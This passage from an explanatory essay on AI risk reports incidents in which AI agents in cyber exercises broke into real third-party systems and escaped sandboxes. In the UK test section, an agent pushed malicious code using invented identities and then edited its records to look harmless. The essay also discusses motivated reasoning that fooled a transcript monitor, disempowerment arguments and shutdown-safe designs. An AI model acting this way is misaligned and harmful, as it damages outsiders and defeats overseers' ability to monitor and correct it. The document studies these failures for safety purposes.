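Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It wrote that its target was a real company with real users, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Evidence that the business had existed for years made little difference. Opus 4.7 engaged with the company's system in 67 percent of replays with that evidence and 69 percent without it. A notice that access was not permitted cut this to 23 percent, and nearly all of the remaining engagement was reading without changing anything. A direct note from the operator cut engagement to zero.

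The replays also made the research model's original decision to stop less reassuring. When replayed from the point where it had stopped, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time. If every ten actions gave it an independent 5.5 percent chance of stopping, it would have about a 43 percent chance of stopping within 100 actions. If its decisions are closely correlated instead, a model that fails to stop early might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

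Resampling also has weaknesses. In the longer replays, another Claude model simulated the results of the agent's actions, and language models graded most of the output. The replays also began with a record of the agent's earlier behavior, which may encourage more of it. Comparing edited with unedited replays is more reliable than trusting any single percentage, because both share most of these faults.

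### How often it happens again

Anthropic also built new simulated exercises in which the only solution was outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system, in 82 percent of runs. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31 and 33 percent. Those rates are much lower than Mythos 5's but higher than those of the earlier Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which were 21 and 22 percent.

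In every harmful run, the model had written that the systems or the people were fake, and this time they were. An automated auditor was also trying to provoke bad behaviour. The rates are therefore a poor guide to how often agents will do this in ordinary work, where Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely.

### The UK test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, covers 122 runs by seven models on two simulated networks, with the developers' filters against cyberattacks switched off. In 10 of these runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

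In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used several invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. An agent in the same exercise left public messages offering to work with others, and later agents used accounts it had left behind. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty".

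In August, AISI attributed the behaviour to a persistent agent, a hard task, open internet access and the lack of any instruction against targeting people. In some runs, a faulty prompt had also led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. The faulty prompt can't fully explain the behaviour, because agents in other runs had everything they needed to solve the exercise properly and still went outside it.

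AISI could not yet say whether the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the agent's reasoning that GitHub, which hosted the project, was probably real. The agent still treated the project's developers as part of the exercise.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined the question for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the run in simulation. An agent on a long task works from a summary of what it has done so far. They added up to 16 clarifications to this summary, such as that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 would usually answer, if asked, that an attack was out of scope and would harm someone. With all 16, it still continued the attack in every replay, if preparations are counted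 as well as completed steps. When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 replays.

That last result looks worse than Anthropic's, where one blunt message always stopped the agent from continuing on its original route. The position of the message may explain some of the difference. Anthropic put its message directly before the next step, whereas the instruction in the summary had to remain effective for up to 50 turns, and Anthropic had found that reminders weaken after only a few.

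Järviniemi and colleagues call the pattern *motivated reasoning*. They listed 15 clearly invalid arguments that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. Mythos 5, for instance, often argued that a project containing a settings file for an AI coding assistant must belong to an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. All 15 arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas ordinary carelessness should sometimes produce errors in the other direction.

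They then tested eight models in 100 similar invented scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, Opus 4.8 in 8 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 percent. The rate was 1 percent for Opus 5, 0.3 percent for Mythos 5.1, and zero for Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5. The rates for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 are far below the 31 and 33 percent in Anthropic's exercises, which counted a wider range of harmful acts. Mythos 5 did worst in both sets of tests, but the size of any improvement depends heavily on the test.

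The newer Claude models also suspected much more often that their alignment was being tested, so Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell whether the models have better dispositions or are just better at spotting the test. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89 percent of runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated, so it might instead attack less on the real internet than it did in the test.

### Cases at other companies

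OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Scientific American reports that a testing error gave one of Meta's models internet access, and that it then exploited a vulnerability at another company. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite a case in which a Google model got into three outside systems.

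METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, worked with Redwood Research on a brief investigation of the OpenAI case, published in August. Anthropic has since given METR access to its staff and transcripts for a review of all four of its cases, initially over eight weeks. AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR.

### The sociotechnical reading

Much of this looks like an ordinary industrial accident. Anthropic and its contractor misunderstood each other about the internet connection, neither monitored the runs as they happened, and nobody told the agents where to stop. Success meant finding the flag, regardless of any damage to outsiders. That damage fell on third parties who had no say in the exercise, and the first two organizations Anthropic reached had not noticed the break-ins.

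Even the faults in Mythos 5 have a partly organizational history. Anthropic trained two versions. One practised on deliberately impossible tasks, which rewarded it only for accepting failure and leaving the obstacle alone. The other had no such practice and was also penalized for asking unnecessary clarifying questions. This second version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic chose it for release. The company now thinks that removing the practice tasks was a mistake and probably made the model behave worse. A sociotechnical account would predict this sort of trade-off, since staff notice usability more easily than risks to strangers.

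The UK figures count against this reading. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21 percent). With the same open internet and disabled filters, GPT-5.6 Sol took them in 1 of 35 runs (3 percent). The numbers are small, but the setting alone doesn't explain the gap between the two models.

### The instrumental reading

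Capturing a flag is a modest goal with bounded utility. Mythos 5 nonetheless tried to get an email address, a phone number, money, a registry account and a stranger's credentials, each as a step toward the flag. When one route failed, it kept trying others for hours, much as agents in controlled tests took more shortcuts when the official procedure was blocked. Its behavior resembles that of Minsky's theorem-proving machine on a very small scale.

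The OpenAI case fits this reading better than Anthropic's cases do, because nobody had left a connection open, so the models had to break out to reach the internet. But Anthropic found that training also matters. In a simplified simulation of that attack, none of its production models attacked Hugging Face, but a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to reward hack did so in 38 percent of runs. Learning to exploit a proxy in training seems to have made the model more likely to cross other boundaries.

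None of this is strong evidence of convergence, which is a claim about agents with very different goals. These agents all had nearly the same goal, to break into a computer, so it isn't surprising that they sought access to computers. Anthropic did test models on simulated jobs in software, data and operations that an agent could finish only by testing or crossing a boundary. Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in 59 percent of runs, Opus 5 in 15 percent and Mythos 5.1 in none. These results show that the behaviour isn't confined to hacking exercises, but they come only from jobs designed to require the forbidden step.

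### What fits neither reading well

Two of Anthropic's four agents were willing to quit, despite the supposed incentive to stay in operation. The early Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its exercise eight times. When researchers replayed the research model's run and gave it a command for ending an impossible task without penalty, it quit every time within four turns of finding its target gone. An agent that simply maximized its chance of getting the flag would have kept looking as long as any chance remained.

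Anthropic also found no goal beyond the assigned task in any of its cases, no coordination between agents and no attempt to evade oversight. The UK case was worse because it included fake identities, edited records and messages to other agents. The deception still served the exercise, though, and was aimed mostly at outsiders.

Oversight could still have failed without any attempt to evade it. Anthropic ran one of its monitors, a language model that reviews transcripts afterwards, on the Mythos 5 case. The monitor flagged about 1 percent of the actions, because the agent's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. According to the instrumental-convergence argument, an agent can be expected to mislead its overseers when it would gain by doing so, but here the same mistaken reasoning may have misled both the agent and the monitor.

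The sociotechnical account doesn't readily explain that reasoning either. A narrow objective can explain why an agent gives no weight to a stranger's database, but not why it misreads evidence that it reads correctly in another context. The most likely link is training, if models get more reward when they rationalize their way past an obstacle. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect this, but Anthropic found that milder forms of biased reasoning did not become more common as training went on, and it has not identified a root cause.

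### Which single change would have prevented each case?

In each case, a single change to the setting would probably have prevented the break-in, and so would a single change to the agent.

| Case | Change to the setting | Change to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 and PyPI | Close the internet connection | Stop at the first good evidence that the registry is real |
| Opus 4.7 and the real company | State that the company is off limits | Check who authorized the attack |
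| Research model | Provide a way to end an impossible task | Stop when the target disappears |
| Early Opus 4.6 | Repair the command for giving up | Do nothing more after trying to give up |
| UK test | Limit the internet to the tools the task needs | Refuse to deceive people outside the test |

Closing the internet connection would have prevented all four of Anthropic's cases. Clearer instructions are less dependable. In July, Anthropic thought Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had explained which systems were in scope. A direct note stopped Opus 4.7 in every replay. But Mythos 5 still did something severely harmful in 82 percent of Anthropic's later exercises, even though they stated the scope.

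Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI cases involved different failures, but that in all of them nobody was monitoring the agents. Live monitoring would probably have shortened most of the runs, but the response would have had to be fast, since the PyPI package reached 15 systems in under an hour.

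The fact that a change would have prevented a break-in doesn't show which explanation of it is right. If a driver with worn brakes skids on an icy road, either better brakes or salt on the road might have prevented the crash. Similarly, cutting off internet access would stop a muddled agent, a reckless one, and one that wanted power for its own sake, so the success of that remedy wouldn't show which kind of agent was involved.

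Comparisons that change one thing at a time are more informative, and they give some support to both explanations. Mythos 5 misbehaved far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol in the same setting. The research model broke into systems when it had no working exit, but gave up when it had one. Neither comparison shows what an agent would do with a goal that lasted beyond one exercise.

The easiest remedy is to cut agents off from the internet, but much of the work companies want agents to do, such as booking travel or maintaining public software, requires access to it. AISI (2026) says that test environments must prevent harm however the models behave. Anthropic agrees that secure infrastructure is necessary, but says Claude should also behave well when other protections fail.

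## Whether people can lose control without an AI that seeks power

People stopped the worst acts of the 2026 break-ins by ordinary means. PyPI removed the malicious package within an hour, and the maintainer of the software project refused the malicious code. This could be taken as evidence that AI systems can do lasting damage only if they seek enough power to prevent such correction. Carlsmith considers systems that don't seek power less dangerous for roughly this reason. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who left Google to warn about AI, making a similar distinction in 2023. He said his fears differed from the ethical concerns of the researcher Timnit Gebru, which he did not consider "existentially serious".

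On this view, the harms in the sociotechnical account can be widespread and unjust, but people will still be able to correct them. That assumes regulators, courts, unions and voters will keep their influence as AI systems take over more of the work around them. Several researchers argue that these groups might lose it even if every system does what its owner wants.

### Institutions that need people

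Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These institutions also can't run without human work and thought, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

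Suppose a government cares only about its revenue. It collects $80 billion a year from taxes on wages and $20 billion from taxes on AI companies. A minister proposes diverting electricity from homes and offices to data centres, which would cut wages by 10 percent and raise the companies' profits by 10 percent. The government would lose $8 billion and gain $2 billion, so it rejects the plan. Years later, the companies pay $80 billion and workers pay $20 billion. The same plan would now gain $8 billion and lose $2 billion, so the government adopts it. The government still cares only about revenue, and no AI system has sought power.

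Real governments care about more than revenue, and the workers in this example could vote the government out. But deliberate controls also lose force when people become easy to replace. A strike or boycott hurts a company only if it needs those workers or customers. At the end of this process, people would be disempowered in Kulveit and colleagues' sense, no longer able to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes.

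### The economy

In the US, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy, and pay for labour has stayed near 60 percent of the economy for over a century. People therefore do most of the producing and buying. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved on to new ones. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could be different because it may take over the new tasks too.

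Companies would have strong reasons to switch from workers to AI. They can copy a trained system for the cost of the computers it runs on, without paying it a minimum wage or making social security contributions. Expecting automation can also speed it up. If students and employers think a profession will disappear, they stop paying for training, and the people left in it become less able to compete. In Kulveit and colleagues' simplified model, wages rise for a while and then collapse before automation is complete, so rising pay would not prove that workers were safe.

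People could lose influence while getting richer. Suppose they direct $90 of every $100 spent in an economy, and AI systems working for companies direct the other $10. If people's spending grows by 2 percent a year and the systems' spending by 15 percent, then after 30 years people spend $163 and the systems spend $662. People can buy 81 percent more, but their share of spending has fallen from 90 to 20 percent. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative disempowerment*.

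In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to get even necessities. This could happen first with things whose supply can barely grow, such as land. If people and AI systems in the example spend the same fraction of their money on renting land, people's share of the land also falls from 90 to 20 percent, even though their incomes are higher.

The example depends on what it means for an AI system to direct money. If shareholders still decide how the companies use the money, power has moved from most people to shareholders, which is a different problem from people losing power to machines.

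### Culture and the state

Kulveit and colleagues argue that ideas and customs compete to spread from person to person. A creed that ruins its followers tends to lose them, which has limited how harmful a lasting creed can be. AI systems that write, recommend and repeat ideas could keep such a creed going without human followers. Their early example of an idea that machines help to spread is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and other companies' models can now take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm and companies now usually train it out, so it is weak evidence for the claim about culture, which is also the hardest part of the argument to test.

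The argument about the state has more historical support. States have paid for schools and extended political rights partly because they needed skilled workers, taxpayers and motivated soldiers. Governments funded by oil can be less responsive to their citizens because they need less from them. Even a dictator needs people to staff the police and the army, and those people can refuse an order. Automated surveillance and weapons would remove that check and make protests easier to prevent.

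A government can stay responsive to its people for reasons other than dependence on their taxes. Norway earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy, which suggests that institutions built while a state needed its people can outlast that need. Kulveit and colleagues would probably reply that Norway still depends on Norwegians for nearly everything else.

One institution may not be able to make up for the failure of another. If people lost their wages, for instance, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But people would then depend on the state for their living when the state no longer depended on them for revenue. Kulveit and colleagues also point out that companies can use money to change laws and attitudes, as the tobacco industry did for decades. So the regulator who could correct the landlords' pricing software may also be losing independence.

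### Sudden and accumulated catastrophes

Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI could cause human extinction or a decline from which humanity cannot recover. A *decisive* catastrophe results from one abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. In an *accumulative* catastrophe, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a further shock causes it to collapse.

Her example is set in 2040. Fabricated videos have made people distrust what they see, criminals break into household devices, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then a cyberattack cuts power across three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, governments are too busy at home to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

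The earlier damage matters because it makes a society's safeguards more likely to all fail at once. Suppose a country can get through a long blackout if at least one of three things holds up: its banks, public trust in official advice, or help from its neighbours. If each has an independent 90 percent chance of holding up, all three fail in one in 1,000 blackouts. If years of smaller harms reduce each chance to 50 percent, all three fail in one in eight. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, each failure also makes the others more likely, so the odds would be worse.

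This is a good reason not to sort harms into "social" and "existential" by looking at each one alone. But the scenario only illustrates a possibility, with no estimate of how likely it is. Its final shock is also an enormous deliberate attack, which could be catastrophic even in a healthy society.

The catastrophe Kasirzadeh describes ends in breakdown, but the institutions Kulveit and colleagues describe could keep working smoothly, with fast growth and little crime. People watching for blackouts and riots might miss this kind of loss of control.

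### Power that nobody holds, or only a few

Chan and colleagues use the term *collective disempowerment* for a community's loss of the ability to decide together how to govern itself. In one form, all people can lose power, either because a society hands a function such as tax policy to an AI system or because many separate groups each delegate a little more. Each group may think its own contribution to the risk is too small to worry about. In the other form, power can become concentrated in a "coding elite" of software developers, technology executives, investors and professors, who would control the systems that everyone else relies on.

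Losing control to AI systems could be worse than losing it to people, according to *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024). Voters can remove a president who takes too many risks, and they can usually find out more about why a person made a decision than about why an AI system did. But this comparison is with an elected leader, and citizens can't vote out a dictator or a company's founder either.

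*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns that concentrated power might become irreversible and fix one group's values in place. If developers had trained powerful AI systems in the 1960s, for example, the systems could have had moral defects that many people then would not have noticed.

Obedient AI systems make it easier for a small group to concentrate power, because the group needs fewer human helpers who might refuse. This danger is close to the opposite of the one in the instrumental-convergence argument, where the system stops taking orders. The group is still in control and could decide to share power, whereas if everyone had lost power, nobody could restore it alone.

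### Would people let it happen?

People usually resist such losses. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for describing a largely passive society. He argues that the feedback loops they describe all make matters worse, and that they pay little attention to conflict or organized resistance. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers later destroyed threshing machines. More recently, unions in creative industries have gone on strike for rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organize than the textile workers were.

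Jedlička also expects AI to spread unevenly. The European Union has stricter rules and stronger protection for workers than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls how companies use AI. A single worldwide loss of control is therefore less likely than many different outcomes. The Party's control is only partly reassuring, however, because although humans would still make the decisions, very few people would be involved.

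Predictions of disempowerment might even help prevent it by prompting political action, whereas a rumour that a bank will fail can cause withdrawals that make it fail. Jedlička uses *social singularity* for the point at which people's response to the expected arrival of very advanced AI becomes strong enough to redirect its development.

The criticism is partly unfair. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss why resistance might fail, and they believe people can still intervene. Their argument about dependence also suggests an answer to the historical examples. A writers' strike works because studios need writers, and it would achieve little once studios could do without them. Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived.

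Jedlička imagines that society might drift toward disempowerment for years before unrest suddenly interrupts the drift. His objection is strong if people act while employers and governments still need them, but much weaker if they wait until automated police can stop a protest before it starts.

Kulveit and colleagues also argue that, if adoption is uneven, countries that keep people in charge might give up so much growth that the most powerful economies end up being those where people have the least influence. But a cautious country can be weaker than others as long as it can defend itself and keep trading, and its example could show them an alternative.

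### Why would the loss be permanent?

A city that lets software write its bus timetable can take the job back next year. If it has dismissed everyone who knew how to write one, doing so will take longer and cost more. The loss of control would be permanent only if the city could never again train anyone, or if someone could always prevent it from trying.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that handing decisions to AI doesn't by itself permanently disempower humanity, because people may keep the right to decide, the ability to replace a system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Anyone who predicts a permanent loss of control has to explain why people would have no realistic way to regain it.

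Kasirzadeh considers a similar objection, that humanity has survived the collapse of past civilizations. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, and that COVID-19 showed how quickly a local crisis can disrupt economies everywhere. But her argument also requires that a global collapse would last, and the pandemic is poor evidence for that because most economies recovered.

Kulveit and colleagues argue more convincingly that people would be losing the tools they use to correct mistakes. Owning the machines might not protect them either. Kulveit and colleagues cite England's landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution with great wealth and influence but lost power to entrepreneurs.

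These reasons suggest that recovery would be difficult, but they don't show that it would be impossible. If AI systems still obeyed, the people who commanded them could agree to restore everyone else's influence. They might never agree, because each would fear falling behind the others, but the systems would not try to stop them, whereas an AI system that wanted to keep its power would. The instrumental-convergence argument therefore explains more directly why a loss of control would last, although its proponents still have to show that such systems will exist.

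### Organizations that seek power

Companies and states might themselves be the agents that seek power. Money, market share and political influence help a company whatever it makes, and revenue and weapons help a state whatever its government hopes to achieve. These are convergent instrumental goals, and organizations pursued them long before computers existed.

Competition can make organizations act as if they sought power, even when no one in them plans to. Suppose ten transport companies start with different policies. Some pay generous wages, some keep a person in charge of every important decision, and one hands everything to AI systems and spends the savings on expansion. If the automated company can undercut the others, they will copy it or lose their customers. After some years, most of the surviving companies will behave as if they had set out to grow at any cost, including those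 whose managers dislike it. Kulveit and colleagues quote a 2024 paper by MacInnes and colleagues, which argues that when states compete, "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people".

In a scenario that Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell call the *production web*, automated companies find it faster to trade with each other than with firms that wait for human approval. For example, a mine supplies a factory that builds machines for the mine. Eventually the companies can keep operating without selling anything to people, so they have no commercial reason to protect human well-being.

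The claim about useful means thus applies to organizations almost unchanged. Competition replaces the foresight that Omohundro and Bostrom attribute to an intelligent agent, so an organization needn't plan coherently, and its members needn't even agree with one another. AI companies also have an incentive to resist correction. They already have reason to oppose regulation that would cut their future profits, much as the coffee robot has reason to protect its off switch. But we can't infer the AI systems' goals from this, since the systems may only be doing what the companies ask.

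An AI system that doesn't seek power won't try to get more for itself, but its owner may use it to get more power. This weakens Carlsmith's reason for thinking that such systems are less dangerous. His premises concern systems that seek power in ways nobody intended, so his estimate of the risk leaves out owners who use AI to get power.

One objection is that companies and states have competed for centuries without people losing control altogether. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that these organizations were made of people, who could resign, leak documents or refuse to fire on a crowd. If that is right, competition becomes much more dangerous once organizations can replace their members with AI. Rivals also restrain one another, and Tarsney expects bids for absolute power to be less attractive in a world of many strong competitors. But a balance of power that protects automated companies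 from each other might not protect the people outside them.

### How experts rank these risks

Nobody can test these arguments on a whole society. Experiments have shown that groups of agents can fail people without seeking power, but they haven't tested whether people could lose the ability to step in. Expert opinion is weaker evidence, but it can cover the whole range of dangers. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks.

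They used the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. The three rounds ran between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that nobody takes new measures against AI risks, and again assuming that governments and organizations take pragmatic, cost-effective ones.

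The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm for five of the risks. The 17 percent for misalignment is calculated from the rounded reduction that Saeri and colleagues report.

| Risk | No new measures | Pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities, such as weapons design or deception | 21.5% | 12% |
| People using AI for weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
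| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics, such as a race to release systems | 16.6% | 7% |

These experts evidently think that AI can lead to catastrophe without being misaligned. They gave concentration of power about the same probability as misalignment, and 23.5 percent of them named it among their three greatest concerns, second only to weapons and cyberattacks. They also expected pragmatic measures to help less against concentrated power than against competitive races, even though the two risks had similar probabilities to begin with. One expert's explanation was that the companies developing AI are often in the best position to capture its benefits, which strengthens their position further.

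The exact order means little. The 95 percent confidence interval for power centralization runs from 12.1 to 24.8 percent, and the interval for competitive dynamics is almost as wide. Different experts rated different risks, with 34 to 163 people rating each one. Some had nominated themselves, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. Saeri and colleagues also warn that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with accurate track records do.

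The study's threshold for "catastrophic" harm is also far below a permanent loss of control. More than a million deaths or a worldwide collapse of democracy would qualify, but so would a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which a single severe hurricane can cause. The definition of power centralization covers particular groups gaining power, but not everyone losing it. The experts looked only as far as 2030, while the processes that Kulveit and colleagues describe could take much longer.

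## Which remedies the two explanations share and where they conflict

Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues expected pragmatic measures to roughly halve the probability of catastrophe from the leading AI risks. Which measures to choose depends partly on what causes the harm. The sociotechnical account suggests changing what a system optimizes, the rules around it, and who has a say in both, while the instrumental-convergence argument suggests changing how agents treat shutdown and resources, or building fewer agents.

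### Remedies for narrow objectives

An *impact audit* measures what a system does to people, including those its objective ignores. An audit of rent-setting software, for example, might compare rents and vacancies in similar towns with and without it. According to Chan and colleagues, audits have prompted designers to reduce the harm their systems do. But auditors usually examine systems already in use, and a new agent is hard to audit thoroughly before many people depend on it.

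Chan and colleagues also suggest *reward reports*, which record what a system appears to be optimizing. A report on the rent software might show that it maximizes the combined revenue of competing landlords, which the phrase "pricing support" would leave out. Companies have not always disclosed such information. Of the 67 agents that Casper and colleagues catalogued at the end of 2024, 47 had public documentation, but only 13 had a public safety policy and six had public information about outside safety testing.

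A record of the objective helps only if somebody can challenge that objective. Tenants with a vote on the software's objective could insist that it count their rent as a cost. The software would then reject the higher rent, because tenants lose more than landlords gain. Where affected people are too scattered to vote, a regulator could act for them. Chan and colleagues mention a proposal for an "FDA for algorithms", which would examine each system before release, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with drugs.

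Liability makes an AI system's owner pay for harms that the system's objective leaves out. Suppose a delivery company saves $1 million a year with software that sends vans speeding through residential streets, which causes residents $3 million in harm. If courts make the company pay for all of the harm, it loses $2 million a year by using the software. If residents can prove only a quarter of the harm, the company pays $750,000 and keeps the software. Liability is therefore weakest against systemic and delayed harms, whose causes are hard to prove.

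Competition law can stop rivals from setting prices through a shared program, and a ban can keep a system out of a whole sector. Chan and colleagues suggest that the law could forbid systems above a threshold of agency in areas such as energy, the military, finance, health care and criminal justice. There is no agreed way to measure agency, so any threshold would be somewhat arbitrary at first.

### Agents that accept shutdown

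Developers could try to train an agent to do whatever people want, or at least to dislike resisting shutdown. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, supports both aims but fears that both could fail, because each depends on complicated human preferences. For instance, avoiding shutdown by manipulating the user counts as resisting, but avoiding it by satisfying the user does not. He proposes a simpler aim as an additional safeguard.

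It is hard to make an agent indifferent to shutdown if it can rank any two outcomes. If it values being shut down early and running longer equally, even a slight improvement to the longer run makes it prefer that outcome, and it may then resist shutdown. It may seek shutdown if the early-shutdown outcome improves slightly instead.

Thornley would instead train agents to have *preferences only between same-length trajectories* (POST). A trajectory is roughly a possible life of the agent, ending in shutdown. A POST agent may prefer making 100 paperclips in a week to making 90 in a week. But it has no preference between a life that lasts a week and one that lasts a day, however many paperclips it makes in each. This is a preferential gap, like the one between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album, except that no bonus, however large, would give the agent a preference.

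An agent with Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST) has no preference between lives of different lengths, which here means it chooses between them at random. Developers can train this behavior by giving the agent less reward when it repeatedly picks lives of the same length, while keeping it from remembering its earlier picks. Thornley proves that POST, together with some other conditions, makes an agent maximize expected utility while ignoring the probabilities of being shut down at different times.

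Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that people will shut down a paperclip agent after a day, and otherwise it runs for a week. It makes 10 paperclips in a day or 100 in a week. Disabling the off switch would lower the chance of early shutdown to 10 percent, but the agent would make one fewer paperclip in either case. An ordinary maximizer disables the switch because it then expects 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 99 = 90 paperclips, compared with 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 100 = 55 if it leaves the switch alone. The POST agent compares only runs of the same length. It leaves the switch alone because it then makes 10 paperclips rather than 9 in a day, and 100 rather than 99 in a week.

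The proposal is attractive because it could work even if training has given the agent a bad goal, such as making paperclips. But it works only if the agent would lose something by resisting. If the agent lost nothing by disabling the switch, the two options would tie, and the agent might resist.

Thornley and several collaborators have tried the training on simple agents and on four small language models. They asked the language models questions in which the models could give up some of their score to influence when shutdown would happen. Models trained with the new method did this in a smaller share of their answers than models given ordinary training, by 5 to 20 percentage points. These results are encouraging, but a written question is much easier to control than a long job with real tools.

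Thorstad objects that the training imposes a high "safety tax" by making agents worse at their work. In his example, an agent has two moves to collect coins and can press a button to get three more moves. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects both coins on the board. A POST agent chooses at random between the short game and the long one, and would still do so if the long game offered a thousand coins. Thorstad compares the POST agent to a man who decides not to pay his taxes because he will be richer for it whether or not he goes to jail, forgetting that not paying makes jail more likely.

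This drawback is partly unavoidable, since the training is supposed to produce agents that won't go to any trouble to run longer. It matters more for an agent that has to look after itself, such as a robot that should recharge before its battery dies, than for one whose running time is set by people. Fourie (2025), in *Instrumental goals in advanced AI systems*, argues that people should put less effort into eliminating instrumental goals and more into managing and directing them. Recharging is a good example of an instrumental goal worth keeping.

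Thorstad also doubts that the tax is necessary, because an agent that cares about people would take an urgent request to stop as a sign that carrying on could be disastrous, and would want to stop. That may be true, but Thornley designed his proposal for cases where training has failed to make the agent care.

### Shorter horizons and systems without goals

Developers can also make an agent less dangerous by limiting what it can do. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) suggests confining an agent's knowledge to one field, restricting its actions, or letting it plan only a short way ahead. If seizing a second computer would help only after 20 steps, an agent that looks ten steps ahead has no reason to seize it. Penalizing effort also discourages such plans, provided the penalty covers everything the agent might use. Short planning horizons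 and effort penalties both make the agent less useful to companies that want it to finish long projects.

The main proposal of Bengio and colleagues is a "Scientist AI" that has no goals and only estimates how likely things are. One part generates theories that could explain the evidence, and another combines them to answer questions. For example, two theories might bear on whether a bridge will fail within ten years. One, with a probability of 80 percent, implies a 1 percent chance of failure. The other, with a probability of 20 percent, implies a 30 percent chance. The system's estimate would be 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 30 = 6.8 percent, whereas a system that used only the more probable theory would give 1 percent.

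Given the evidence and the theories, each question has a single correct probability, so a perfectly trained system could not choose an answer for its effect on the world. Forecasts can still affect what they predict, as when an election forecast changes how people vote. To avoid this, the system could answer as if it had no influence on events.

Bengio and colleagues would also use the system as a *guardrail* that estimates the probability of harm from each action an agent proposes and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. The guardrail would have to be at least as capable as the agent, or the agent might get around it. Someone would also have to decide what counts as harm, because a guardrail that checked only for injuries and break-ins would allow a $100 rent increase.

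A user could turn the Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next to achieve some goal and carrying out the answers. A user could also ask it for help with a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues propose using another copy of the system to screen such requests, but they say that technical measures are not enough without laws and international treaties. Real neural networks would only approximate the correct probabilities, so the design's safety depends on how large the errors are and whether they favour any particular outcome.

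### How each remedy fares against the other threat

The first six remedies in the table come from the sociotechnical account, so the table shows whether they would work against a power-seeking agent. For the last four, it shows whether they would work against harm from a narrow objective.

| Remedy | Does it help with the other threat? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Impact audits | A little | Auditors may notice unexplained purchases or copied files, but an agent that recognizes the audit can behave well until it ends |
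| Reward reports | A little | Readers can see whether the objective rewards staying in operation, but not what goal the system actually learned |
| A say for affected people | A little | People can demand an off switch, but their vote does not make the agent respect it |
| Liability | Partly | Developers who expect to pay for break-ins take more care, but nobody could collect damages after a permanent loss of control |
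| Competition law | Uncertain | Strong rivals make a bid for total control less attractive, but they may also hurry one another |
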